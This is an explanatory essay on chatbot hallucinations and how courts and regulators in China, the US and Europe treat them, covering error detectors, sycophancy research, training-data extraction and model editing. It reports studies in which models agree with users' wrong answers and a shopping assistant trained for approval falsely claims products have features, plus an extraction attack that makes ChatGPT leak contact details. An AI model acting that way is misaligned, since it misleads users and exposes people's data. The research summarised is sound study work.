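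A detector can work before the model has written anything. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one probe for each layer at the last token of the prompt and averages their scores. Across six open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, the AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 on simple statements already labelled true or false, and between 0.71 and 0.81 for predicting errors in the models' own answers to TruthfulQA.

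The lower range is the relevant one for a chatbot. It is still a useful result because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model may repeat in every sample. A product could use such a detector to decide when to search the web or decline before the user sees a false answer. But Guo and colleagues trained and tested it on questions from the same set, so its AUC on an unfamiliar topic could be much lower. Because the score is calculated before the answer, it also cannot distinguish a sample that happens to be right from one that happens to be wrong.

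There is no clear public evidence that any company runs a detector of this kind in a consumer chatbot. Accounts of the Hangzhou case mention retrieval, warnings and several layers of guardrails, but no software that reads activations for signs of error. Companies have offered checks that work from outside the model. In 2023, Google added a button to its Bard chatbot that compared an answer with search results and highlighted statements the results supported or contradicted. The check ran only when a user requested it, which kept costs down.

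### What a detector does to 1,000 claims

A provider cannot tell from an AUC alone what share of a detector's flags will be right, because this also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. A detector catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are right.

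The usefulness of the flags depends on what is done with them. If the product deletes every flagged claim, users lose 95 true statements along with 40 false ones. If a person or a search tool checks the flagged claims, they find four fifths of the errors by examining 135 claims rather than 1,000. Ten of the 865 unflagged claims are false, an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 5% for all 1,000. That is an improvement, but nobody could certify the unflagged claims as accurate when some are still false.

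When a chatbot makes more errors, a larger share of the same detector's flags are right. A Tsinghua University team reported in February 2025 that several popular models hallucinated at rates above 19% in tests of factual accuracy. With 190 false claims in 1,000, the detector would flag 152 of them and 81 true ones, so 65% of its flags would be right. With five false claims in 1,000, only about 4% of its flags would be right. As chatbots become more accurate, a detector has to improve too, or nearly all of its flags will be wrong.

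The detector in this example is also better than most of those in the experiments. Guo and colleagues use a standard formula that applies when the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width:

AUC = Φ(Δ/√2)

Here Δ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of true claims, it catches a share Φ(Δ − 1.28) of the false ones. For the 50 false claims in 1,000, this gives:

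| AUC | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 0.78 | 21 | 95 | 18% |
| 0.57 | 8 | 95 | 7% |

The second row has the AUC that Obeso and colleagues reported for invented names, dates and citations. The third has the best result on a new topic from Yao and colleagues' detector, and the last has the best such result from the older probe with Llama-2-7B. These figures are only a rough guide, because real scores may not follow bell curves and the studies tested different things. But they suggest that, at this rate of false alarms, even a good current detector would miss more than half of the errors on topics it has not seen.

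### Which checks are feasible

The Hangzhou court was right that a provider cannot review everything its chatbot generates, if "reviewing" an answer means establishing that it is accurate. No detector is nearly accurate enough, and a search cannot settle claims that sources don't address or disagree about. The court's statement is harder to defend if reviewing means giving each answer a rough risk score, because the provider has access to the model's activations and scoring takes very little compute. The provider would still have to decide what to do with the score, and hiding every suspicious answer would probably make the product worse.

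Checking a few answers thoroughly is also feasible. Liang disputed one fact, and the university's admissions page settled it. A product could respond to an objection like his by searching again and comparing the result with its earlier answer. The app already used retrieval, and it is not clear why retrieval didn't find the page or whether the app searched again when he objected. A plaintiff who could show that competitors' products recheck disputed answers this way would have a more promising case than one who demanded that the company check everything.

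Other Chinese courts expected more of a provider in a case where the false claim was about a crime. Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his name on Baidu in 2024 and found an AI answer stating that he had received a three-year prison sentence, next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. *【法治舆情】舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), an article in China's national legal newspaper 法治日报, reports that Baidu called hallucinations unforeseeable and an accident of an early stage of the technology. The courts still found Baidu at fault, but did not award Li damages, partly because the technology is still young and Baidu had tried to fix the problem.

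The appeal court in Nanjing reasoned that because the provider had combined, processed and published the information, it had a higher duty to review it, according to 中财网's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026). This resembles the Munich judges' view of AI Overviews. The two Chinese rulings are compatible, since Li's reputation has stronger legal protection than the purely financial interest that Liang claimed. The technical task was also smaller, because accusations of crime against named people are a small share of what a search engine's AI writes, and software can pick them out. The provider could then check each one far more thoroughly, for instance by requiring a source that connects the named person with the conviction.

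The Hangzhou court's standard can become stricter over time. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge there, explained that fault depends on whether a developer uses measures that are both current in the industry and proven effective. Retrieval met that standard in 2025. Detectors that read activations do not meet it yet, because they lose accuracy on unfamiliar topics and companies do not appear to use them widely. The stricter duties for healthcare services could come to include detectors sooner, since a provider with a narrow subject can train a detector on it. In Yao and colleagues' test, training on biomedical questions raised the best AUC on that subject from 0.78 to 0.86.

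## American officials who blame training for approval or for ideology

A second search might have corrected the Hangzhou chatbot's error, because the missing fact was on the university's website. The White House and a coalition of state attorneys general are worried about a different kind of error, where a model could have answered correctly but its developer trained it to put something else first. The attorneys general blame training that rewards models for winning users' approval, and the White House blames training that instills an ideology. Both place the cause in post-training, which most other official explanations leave out.

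The two accounts came out two days apart. The attorneys general sent their letter on 9 December 2025. On 11 December, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and his budget office issued rules for buying language models. Colorado's attorney general signed the letter, and Colorado's AI law is the only state law the order names as an example.

### The letter on sycophantic and delusional outputs

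The Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and makers of companion chatbots such as Replika. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter links chatbots to several deaths, including the suicides of two teenagers, and quotes replies that assured troubled users they were sane.

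It defines sycophancy as what happens when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for instance by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers instead of improving the answers. It defines a "delusional output" as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including one in which a chatbot presents itself as human. This second definition is broad enough to cover an invented court case or a wrong birthday, which may have nothing to do with approval.

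The attorneys general attribute sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they say is known to favour outputs that "match user beliefs over truthful, objective outputs". They write that the problem grows when developers give this training too much influence, for example by rewarding responses that get thumbs-up clicks. They cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues, and OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users. This explanation therefore has more research behind it than most of the others.

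In their letter, the attorneys general asked for 16 changes and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit. Some address the supposed cause, including teaching the models' human raters about sycophancy, keeping safety decisions separate from revenue, and publishing what changed in training after an incident. Others would make sense whatever the cause, such as testing before release, independent audits, and recalling a product if the company cannot stop its dangerous outputs. The attorneys general relied on existing state laws about defective products, warnings and deceptive practices.

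### How ratings can reward agreement

Developers commonly turn ratings into training in two steps. They first train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r that predicts people's choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

They then train the chatbot's model to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

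old probability × exp(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the more influence the ratings have.

Suppose that before training, a model corrects a mistaken user 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, perhaps because they don't know the facts either. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 1, the model agrees 27% of the time. With β = 0.1, it agrees 94% of the time, so a mild preference among raters has a large effect on the model's answers. This is roughly what the attorneys general mean by too much influence.

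But if the raters had preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, the same training with β = 0.1 would have made the model correct the user more than 99% of the time. The method amplifies whatever raters prefer, so it would also amplify a political view if a developer told raters to favour answers that expressed it. The two official explanations therefore describe much the same mechanism with different goals.

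Sharma and colleagues analysed collections of real ratings and found a bias towards agreement. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that whether feedback increases sycophancy depends on the kind of feedback. The company had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it thought this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### What happens inside a model that gives in

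In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how easily models give in to a user's wrong answer. They asked seven models, most with about seven billion weights, multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, then asked again with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made almost no difference. Models gave in less often when the prompt attributed the opinion to other people ("They believe...").

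These figures do not measure the effect of human feedback, because two of the seven models, OPT and Pythia, had no training on ratings and also gave the suggested answer. They may have just repeated the letter in the prompt, since models of that age and size do little better than guessing on such questions. The attorneys general are right that ratings can cause sycophancy, but pretraining can also make a model tend to agree.

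The researchers then looked inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After each layer, they converted the activations into scores for the four options, as if the model had to answer at that point. They rescaled each option's score l to run from 0 for the least favoured option to 1 for the most favoured:

decision score = (l − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the four scores are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the second option gets (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. In the first ten layers of Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out. When the prompt contained no opinion, a preference for the correct answer developed in the later layers, but when it did, the user's answer began to strengthen at about layer 16 and dominated from about layer 19. Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between the two versions of a question and found that changes at the critical layers could reduce sycophancy, which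 makes it more likely that those layers help cause it.

In the paper's results for Llama, the model under pressure never formed a strong preference for the correct answer, although the title suggests that it first settles on the truth and then overrides it. The fact was still in the weights, since the model could give it when the user expressed no opinion. It could also have been present in the activations in a form that this method misses, because the method reads only what already points towards one of the four letters. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title that models still represent the truth while agreeing with the user. A truth probe that still marked the user's answer as false while the model agreed with it would be good evidence for that claim.

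Sycophancy may also be more than one thing. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement on questions that have a correct answer with agreement on matters of opinion. Gemma-3-12B's internal representations of the two were fairly unified, while Llama-3.1-8B's were more separate. A model trained to stop agreeing that 7 × 8 is 54 may therefore still praise users' business plans too readily. The attorneys general use the same word for both kinds of agreement and for encouraging anger and impulsive decisions.

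### A shopping assistant trained to please

Clearer evidence about training comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, who tested a model before and after training on immediate user satisfaction. The model played a shopping assistant. It had a table of product data, while the user could see only the prices and wanted a particular feature. For the cheapest product, the table showed that the feature was present, showed that it was absent, or gave no information, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. Another language model classified what the assistant told the user. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature:

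| Product data | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Since the three kinds of scenario were equally common, the product data supported about 73% of the assistant's positive claims before the training and 39% afterwards. Missing knowledge cannot explain the false claims in the last row, because the correct information was in the prompt.

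Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it could still tell. They asked it separately, as a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature, and took the probability of its answer as its belief p. They compared p with the claim it made to the user, using a measure they call the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|, with r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) × √(q(1 − q))

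Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. Suppose the model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two a probability of 0.1, so σ = 0.4. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r = (0.8/0.4) × 0.5 = 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one statement from each pair and denies the other two, the averages are equal, r = 0 and the index is 1, which means its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. A model that always asserted the opposite of its belief would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

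After the training, the model made many more confident claims, especially where its measured belief was low. The association between the product data and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it.

"Belief" is a strong word here, because the researchers inferred it from the model's output in a different format and did not examine the activations. Still, the result shows that the model could give better information than it gave the shopper. The training was also an extreme case. It rewarded satisfaction before the user could know whether the product had the feature, whereas commercial developers use other rewards alongside such ratings. The experiment is strong evidence that training for approval can produce false statements, but it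 doesn't show how many errors in today's chatbots have this cause.

### The White House orders and what followed

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

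The order's main example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures because it was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) This evidently refers to Google's Gemini in February 2024. Google blamed tuning that was meant to make pictures show a range of people but did not allow for requests where that was wrong. The order's other two examples are a refusal to produce certain pictures and a judgement that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. None of the three is a false factual statement in text, and the order cites no experiment, so its explanation of why language models err is a folk theory.

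The second order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies the idea to state laws. It warns that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". It tells the Commerce Department to list state laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs", and gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides them.

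*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, gives the details for government purchases. Every vendor must supply basic documents, such as a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, and give users a way to report biased outputs. Agencies can also ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, what standing instructions the model receives, and what the developer changed to comply with any other government's rules. Asking about more than training is sensible, because a hidden instruction or a filter can slant an answer without any training. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued its own guidance on putting the two principles into contracts.

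On 1 July 2026, more than three months after its deadline, the FTC announced a proposal that could make it unlawful to train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses, according to Rozen and Godoy's *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026). The FTC invited comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until 31 July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

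The FTC reasons that AI companies have led customers to expect the most accurate answer the technology allows, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another goal deceives them. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company could not defend itself by citing a state law that requires the steering. It could do so by telling users clearly and prominently, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The FTC would not treat hallucinations caused by technical limits as deceptive in themselves, though a company could still break the law by understating how often they happen.

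Sycophancy doesn't clearly fit either of the FTC's categories. It is not simply a technical limit, because it can result from what a developer chose to reward. But even the attorneys general call it unintended, so it is not clearly the "intentional, design-based steering" that Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) identifies as the FTC's target. Still, a company that trains on thumbs-up clicks knows it is training for approval, and few users would expect approval to come before accuracy. Spencer Fane notes that the FTC would treat a profit motive like any other. The FTC's argument about hidden goals therefore seems to apply at least as well to a chatbot knowingly trained to flatter as to a "woke" one.

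### Whether there is a truthful output to alter

A pretrained model has only probabilities learned from both true and false text, which is how GPT-3 came to repeat popular misconceptions. The phrase "truthful outputs" wrongly suggests that a model starts with a true answer and that later interference changes it. Developers have to alter a pretrained model's outputs to make them more truthful, so an altered output isn't necessarily distorted.

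A more modest version of the White House's claim is right, because post-training can keep better information out of a model's replies. The shopping assistant gave fairly accurate answers until further training made them much worse. The censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights shows that political aims can have a similar effect.

Whether Colorado's law has this effect is a separate question. Laws against discrimination mainly cover decisions such as hiring and lending. A ranking of job applicants is not true or false in the way that a statement about Paris is, though it may rest on predictions that turn out right or wrong. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 80% of applicants from one group will repay their loans, but 90% do. Raising the prediction to 90% makes it both fairer and more accurate. If 80% is correct and the developer raises it to 90% for fear of liability, the prediction becomes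 less accurate.

The White House has the second case in mind. Its use of "may" is fair, but it offers no example. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center says the FTC wrongly treats any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy. This is correct for the first case. Only tests of the particular system can show which case applies. Colorado has since revised its law, though the FTC thinks the new version raises similar concerns.

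### Accuracy, calibration and political slant

Post-training often makes models more truthful, which neither group of officials mentions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a post-trained version. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. However, a version trained only on example answers, without ratings, made things up even less often. That result fits the attorneys general's suspicion of ratings better than the comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT does. Post-training can also make a model abstain more often, although scoring that rewards guessing has the opposite effect.

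Post-training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after it. The formula for training on ratings suggests why. In the invented example, the model ended up agreeing with the user 94% of the time, but that figure reflects what raters liked and how strongly the training favored it, rather than the chance that the user is right. The model may still keep a confidence signal, since Kumaran and colleagues found that finished chat models use one when they decide whether to abstain.

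There is also some evidence for a political shift. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people than the purely pretrained models did. This supports the White House's view that post-training can move a model to the left, but the study measured opinions on subjects such as gun laws, not factual errors, and the shift can happen without anyone intending it.

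Training for accuracy may cause some of the political bias. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, and these models then tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The reason is unclear, though the examples of true and false statements may have had a hidden slant. If the result holds more widely, an agency that demands both truth-seeking and neutrality could find that the usual way of training for truth-seeking makes neutrality harder to achieve.

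Liang and colleagues also tested five commercial and open models on political questions. The most common fault was vague wording, such as "many experts say", which avoids a firm statement. A developer trying to avoid accusations of bias might well produce more of this wording. It would look neutral but do little for the truth-seeking that the first order also requires.

### Remedies when the model has the answer

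A model that lacks a fact should be given a source or decline to answer. The shopping assistant already had the source in its prompt and misreported it, so retrieval would not have helped. Asking the same question ten times and comparing the answers may not help either if the model agrees with the user every time.

A better test for sycophancy is to take questions that a model answers correctly when asked neutrally, add a wrong opinion, and count how many answers change. This excludes questions the model could not answer anyway, which the 63.7% figure includes. Developers can then change what they reward, for instance by having raters check the facts first or asking shoppers for a rating after they have used the product. Users can protect themselves a little by leaving out their own view. A lawyer who asks what a case decided will probably get a more reliable answer than one who writes "I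 believe this case supports my client" and asks for confirmation.

Wording a prompt neutrally does not remove a slant the developer built in, because the model gives the slanted answer to everyone. The budget office takes a more useful approach here, suggesting tests with pairs of prompts on political topics and asking for disclosure of the instructions and training choices behind the answers. Users can then see which way an answer may lean, but they still need another source to find out whether it is true.

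The requirement to collect users' complaints about biased outputs needs more care. Complaints can reveal a slant that the vendor's own tests missed. But if a vendor used them directly as a training reward, the model would learn to please the people who complain, and the government's requirement would add to the sycophancy that the attorneys general want to reduce.

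## European data protection authorities on whether a model stores facts about people

When a chatbot says something false about a person, that person usually wants the one statement changed, whereas complaints about slanted answers ask a developer to change how it trains a model in general. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to give people the right to such a correction. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. It also lets people ask for a copy of the data held about them. How these rights apply to a language model depends partly on whether the model holds any data about the person, and European authorities disagree about that.

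### Two complaints against OpenAI

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but this would block all information about him.

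The second complaint concerns a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. But it got his home town right, and noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out that he does have three sons, with an age gap close to the one in the story. The group asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output and "fine-tune" the model to produce accurate results about him.

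Neither complaint has led to a decision. The first went from Austria to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The group's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in late October 2026. The Irish authority now also leads the Holmen case, which noyb listed as pending in late November.

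The two errors probably have different causes. The public figure's birthday may well have appeared in the training text. If so, the model either did not store it or failed to recall it. The murder story probably did not appear there, so there was probably no false record to delete.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has settled a related complaint from the Netherlands, in which someone asked for all the personal data OpenAI had used for training. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data are not indexed by person, but that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address. It found no trace of the complainant's. It also promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training. Such a filter would do little for Holmen, because a model can still invent a crime for someone after true facts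 about him are removed from its training data.

### Hamburg's argument from word fragments

The clearest official argument that models store no personal data is in the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper. It goes roughly like this:

1. Software cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
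2. These fragments mean nothing on their own and also occur in other words.
3. Training adjusts numbers that relate the fragments to one another. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" becomes more likely than "he", which would make "Mühe", the German for "effort".
4. Such numbers describe patterns in the language and contain no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

The commissioner concludes that people's rights to access, correction and erasure cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not the model itself, and that an organisation may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

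The argument fails at the last step. A medical file also consists of letters that occur in other words, but their arrangement makes the file about a patient. Weights also let a model retrieve facts associated with a whole name, which is much more than capturing which fragment tends to follow which. A model that reliably continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" contains information about Jordan, whatever tokens make up his name.

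The Hamburg paper also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key would restore the complete training data from a model. That is correct, but recovering even one sentence of the data can violate someone's privacy.

The commissioner's legal argument is stronger. Under EU case law, data count as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The commissioner doubts that attacks on models meet this standard, because they take expertise and because confirming a result requires access to the training data. A plausible detail might also match the training data by coincidence. But this argument doesn't cover Holmen's case, because he only typed his own name and did not attack the model.

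Other German authorities disagree with Hamburg's. Baden-Württemberg's authority noted in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from the numbers that encode data in an AI system, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Denmark's authority had taken the same view as Hamburg's in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

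### The European board and the Munich lyrics case

Five months after Hamburg, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, wrote in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, "represented through mathematical objects". National authorities must assess whether each model contains personal data. They may treat a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about people in the training set, and also very unlikely that ordinary questions would bring such data out, intentionally or not.

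The board's word "absorbed" is vague, but its test, whether people can get personal data out of the model, is a good one because researchers can run it. Hamburg reasons instead from what the model's numbers look like. The board is less careful when it writes that one may extract "accurate or inaccurate" personal data, because this doesn't distinguish between reading out something the model stored and making something up. The murder story was plainly about Holmen, but it is not evidence that the model had stored anything about him.

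A Munich court took a similar approach in November 2025, in a copyright case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over nine German songs. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and got recognisable but altered versions of the lyrics. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), holds that the models contained the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying.

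OpenAI had argued that users can provoke such outputs, and it demonstrated this with 13 riddles. One asked for six times six and another for roughly the opposite of day, and together the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA, because OpenAI had to steer the chatbot to almost every word, while GEMA had only named a title.

The judges did not decide how memorisation works, because they thought the law did not require it. It was enough that the lyrics could be reproduced from the model's parameters, and nobody had to identify a separate record of each song. The judges compared the model to certain JPEG images, whose information is scattered through the file. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA had also argued that attributing altered lyrics to the real authors violated their personality rights. The judges rejected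 this claim, which is the one most similar to Holmen's.

OpenAI's appeal was still pending before Munich's higher regional court in September 2026, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. On 31 July, the lower court had applied the same reasoning to the music generator Suno, in a judgment that is also not final. GEMA entered identical prompts between four and 176 times for each song in that case, and Morrison Foerster expects this to be a focus of any appeal, in *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

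A Hungarian publisher's case against Google is before the EU's highest court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses the trained model itself but treats the questions about training as hypothetical. He advises the judges not to answer them because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles, according to the press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026). The court may therefore not decide what a model contains.

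Even a final ruling on lyrics would not settle whether a model stores personal data, because copyright protects a particular wording, while a person's birthday is personal data however it is worded.

### Recovering a text and recovering a fact

Saying that a model "stores" information can mean that someone can recover a text from it word for word, that they can recover a fact in any wording, or that the information is held in identifiable weights. Experiments support these claims to very different degrees.

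The evidence is strongest for word-for-word recovery. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, picked 1,800 passages they suspected were memorized and confirmed that 604 came from its training data. One contained a person's name, email address, phone number and postal address. GPT-2 had not been fine-tuned, so Hamburg is wrong to associate such leaks mainly with fine-tuned models.

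For longer texts, researchers calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from the probabilities it gives the tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 30%, which would be a good guess for ordinary prose, the passage has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. For the model to produce the passage half the time, the tokens need an average probability of about 98.6%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B reaches this level for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, though it had memorised little of most other books. In January 2026, *Extracting books from production language models* reported recovering about 77% of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly word for word, without getting around any safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1.

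So the Munich judges were right to rule out coincidence for whole songs. But famous songs and novels appear in the training text many times, and most people's details do not. The most relevant experiment for privacy is in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes produced training text instead, including contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. The Hamburg authority objects that this price leaves out the researchers' expertise and the nine terabytes of text they needed for comparison. That is a fair point about proving a leak, but a phone number is exposed even if the person reading it can't prove where it came from.

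Facts are harder to test, because a short answer can be right by luck. A model that guesses a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, and one that guesses a Norwegian's home town will sometimes name Trondheim. To check for luck, a tester can ask the question many times, in different wordings, and compare the answers with those for similar names. If a model without web access placed Holmen in Trondheim in 40% of its answers, but placed invented people with similar names there in only 5%, it would almost certainly have learned something about him. If both figures were 5%, the correct home town in his story was probably luck. The complaint contains no such comparison, so nobody can tell from it which true details the model had stored.

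Leading models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. The Hamburg authority's claim that models store no information about individuals therefore cannot be right for people with Wikipedia pages.

### Where a fact sits

In the strictest sense, a fact is "stored" if one can find the weights that hold it. Meng, Bau and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find such weights in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the activations for the name, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. Restoring the middle layers at the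 last token of the name had a large effect, and the feed-forward components there seemed to matter most.

They took this as a sign that those components store the fact, and changed the weights there to insert new claims, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edits worked well in their tests, which seemed to confirm that facts are stored there.

A year later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that this inference was wrong. They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and found almost no relationship between how well an edit worked and where the tracing method had located the fact. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. An edit's success depended on the choice of layer, whatever the fact.

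Tracing shows where information passes while the model recalls a fact. An edit adds a new signal that overrides the old one, and can do so at several points along the way. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the developer found the original fact, let alone removed it. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) rephrased questions and read GPT-J's intermediate layers to try to recover facts that editing had supposedly deleted. They succeeded 38% of the time.

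### Correcting one false claim

Suppose a chatbot falsely states that Jonas Berg, a hypothetical plumber in Bergen, was convicted of fraud. The company could try to change the model's weights, filter the output or add the correct information to the prompt.

Meng and colleagues' method treats a feed-forward component as a memory, where a name produces a list of numbers, the key k, and the weights turn the key into associations. Take a single row of weights w, which gives a score w·k for "convicted of fraud". To change that score to a target t, one sets

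w′ = w + (t − w·k) k / |k|²

Let w = (4, 2) and let Berg's key be (1, 0), so his score is 4. Setting t = 0 gives w′ = (0, 2), and his score falls to 0. A man with the key (0, 1) keeps his score of 2. But a third man, who was convicted, has the key (0.8, 0.6). His score falls from 4.4 to 1.2, so the model may stop reporting a true conviction. The real method changes a whole matrix and uses statistics about other keys to limit such damage, but cannot rule it out.

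Published success rates for model editing had long been close to perfect. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that this was largely because the tests fed the model parts of the right answer as it responded. When models had to write the whole answer themselves, success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. The methods also broke down after about 1,000 edits in a row, which is a serious problem for a company whose chatbot could make false claims about millions of people.

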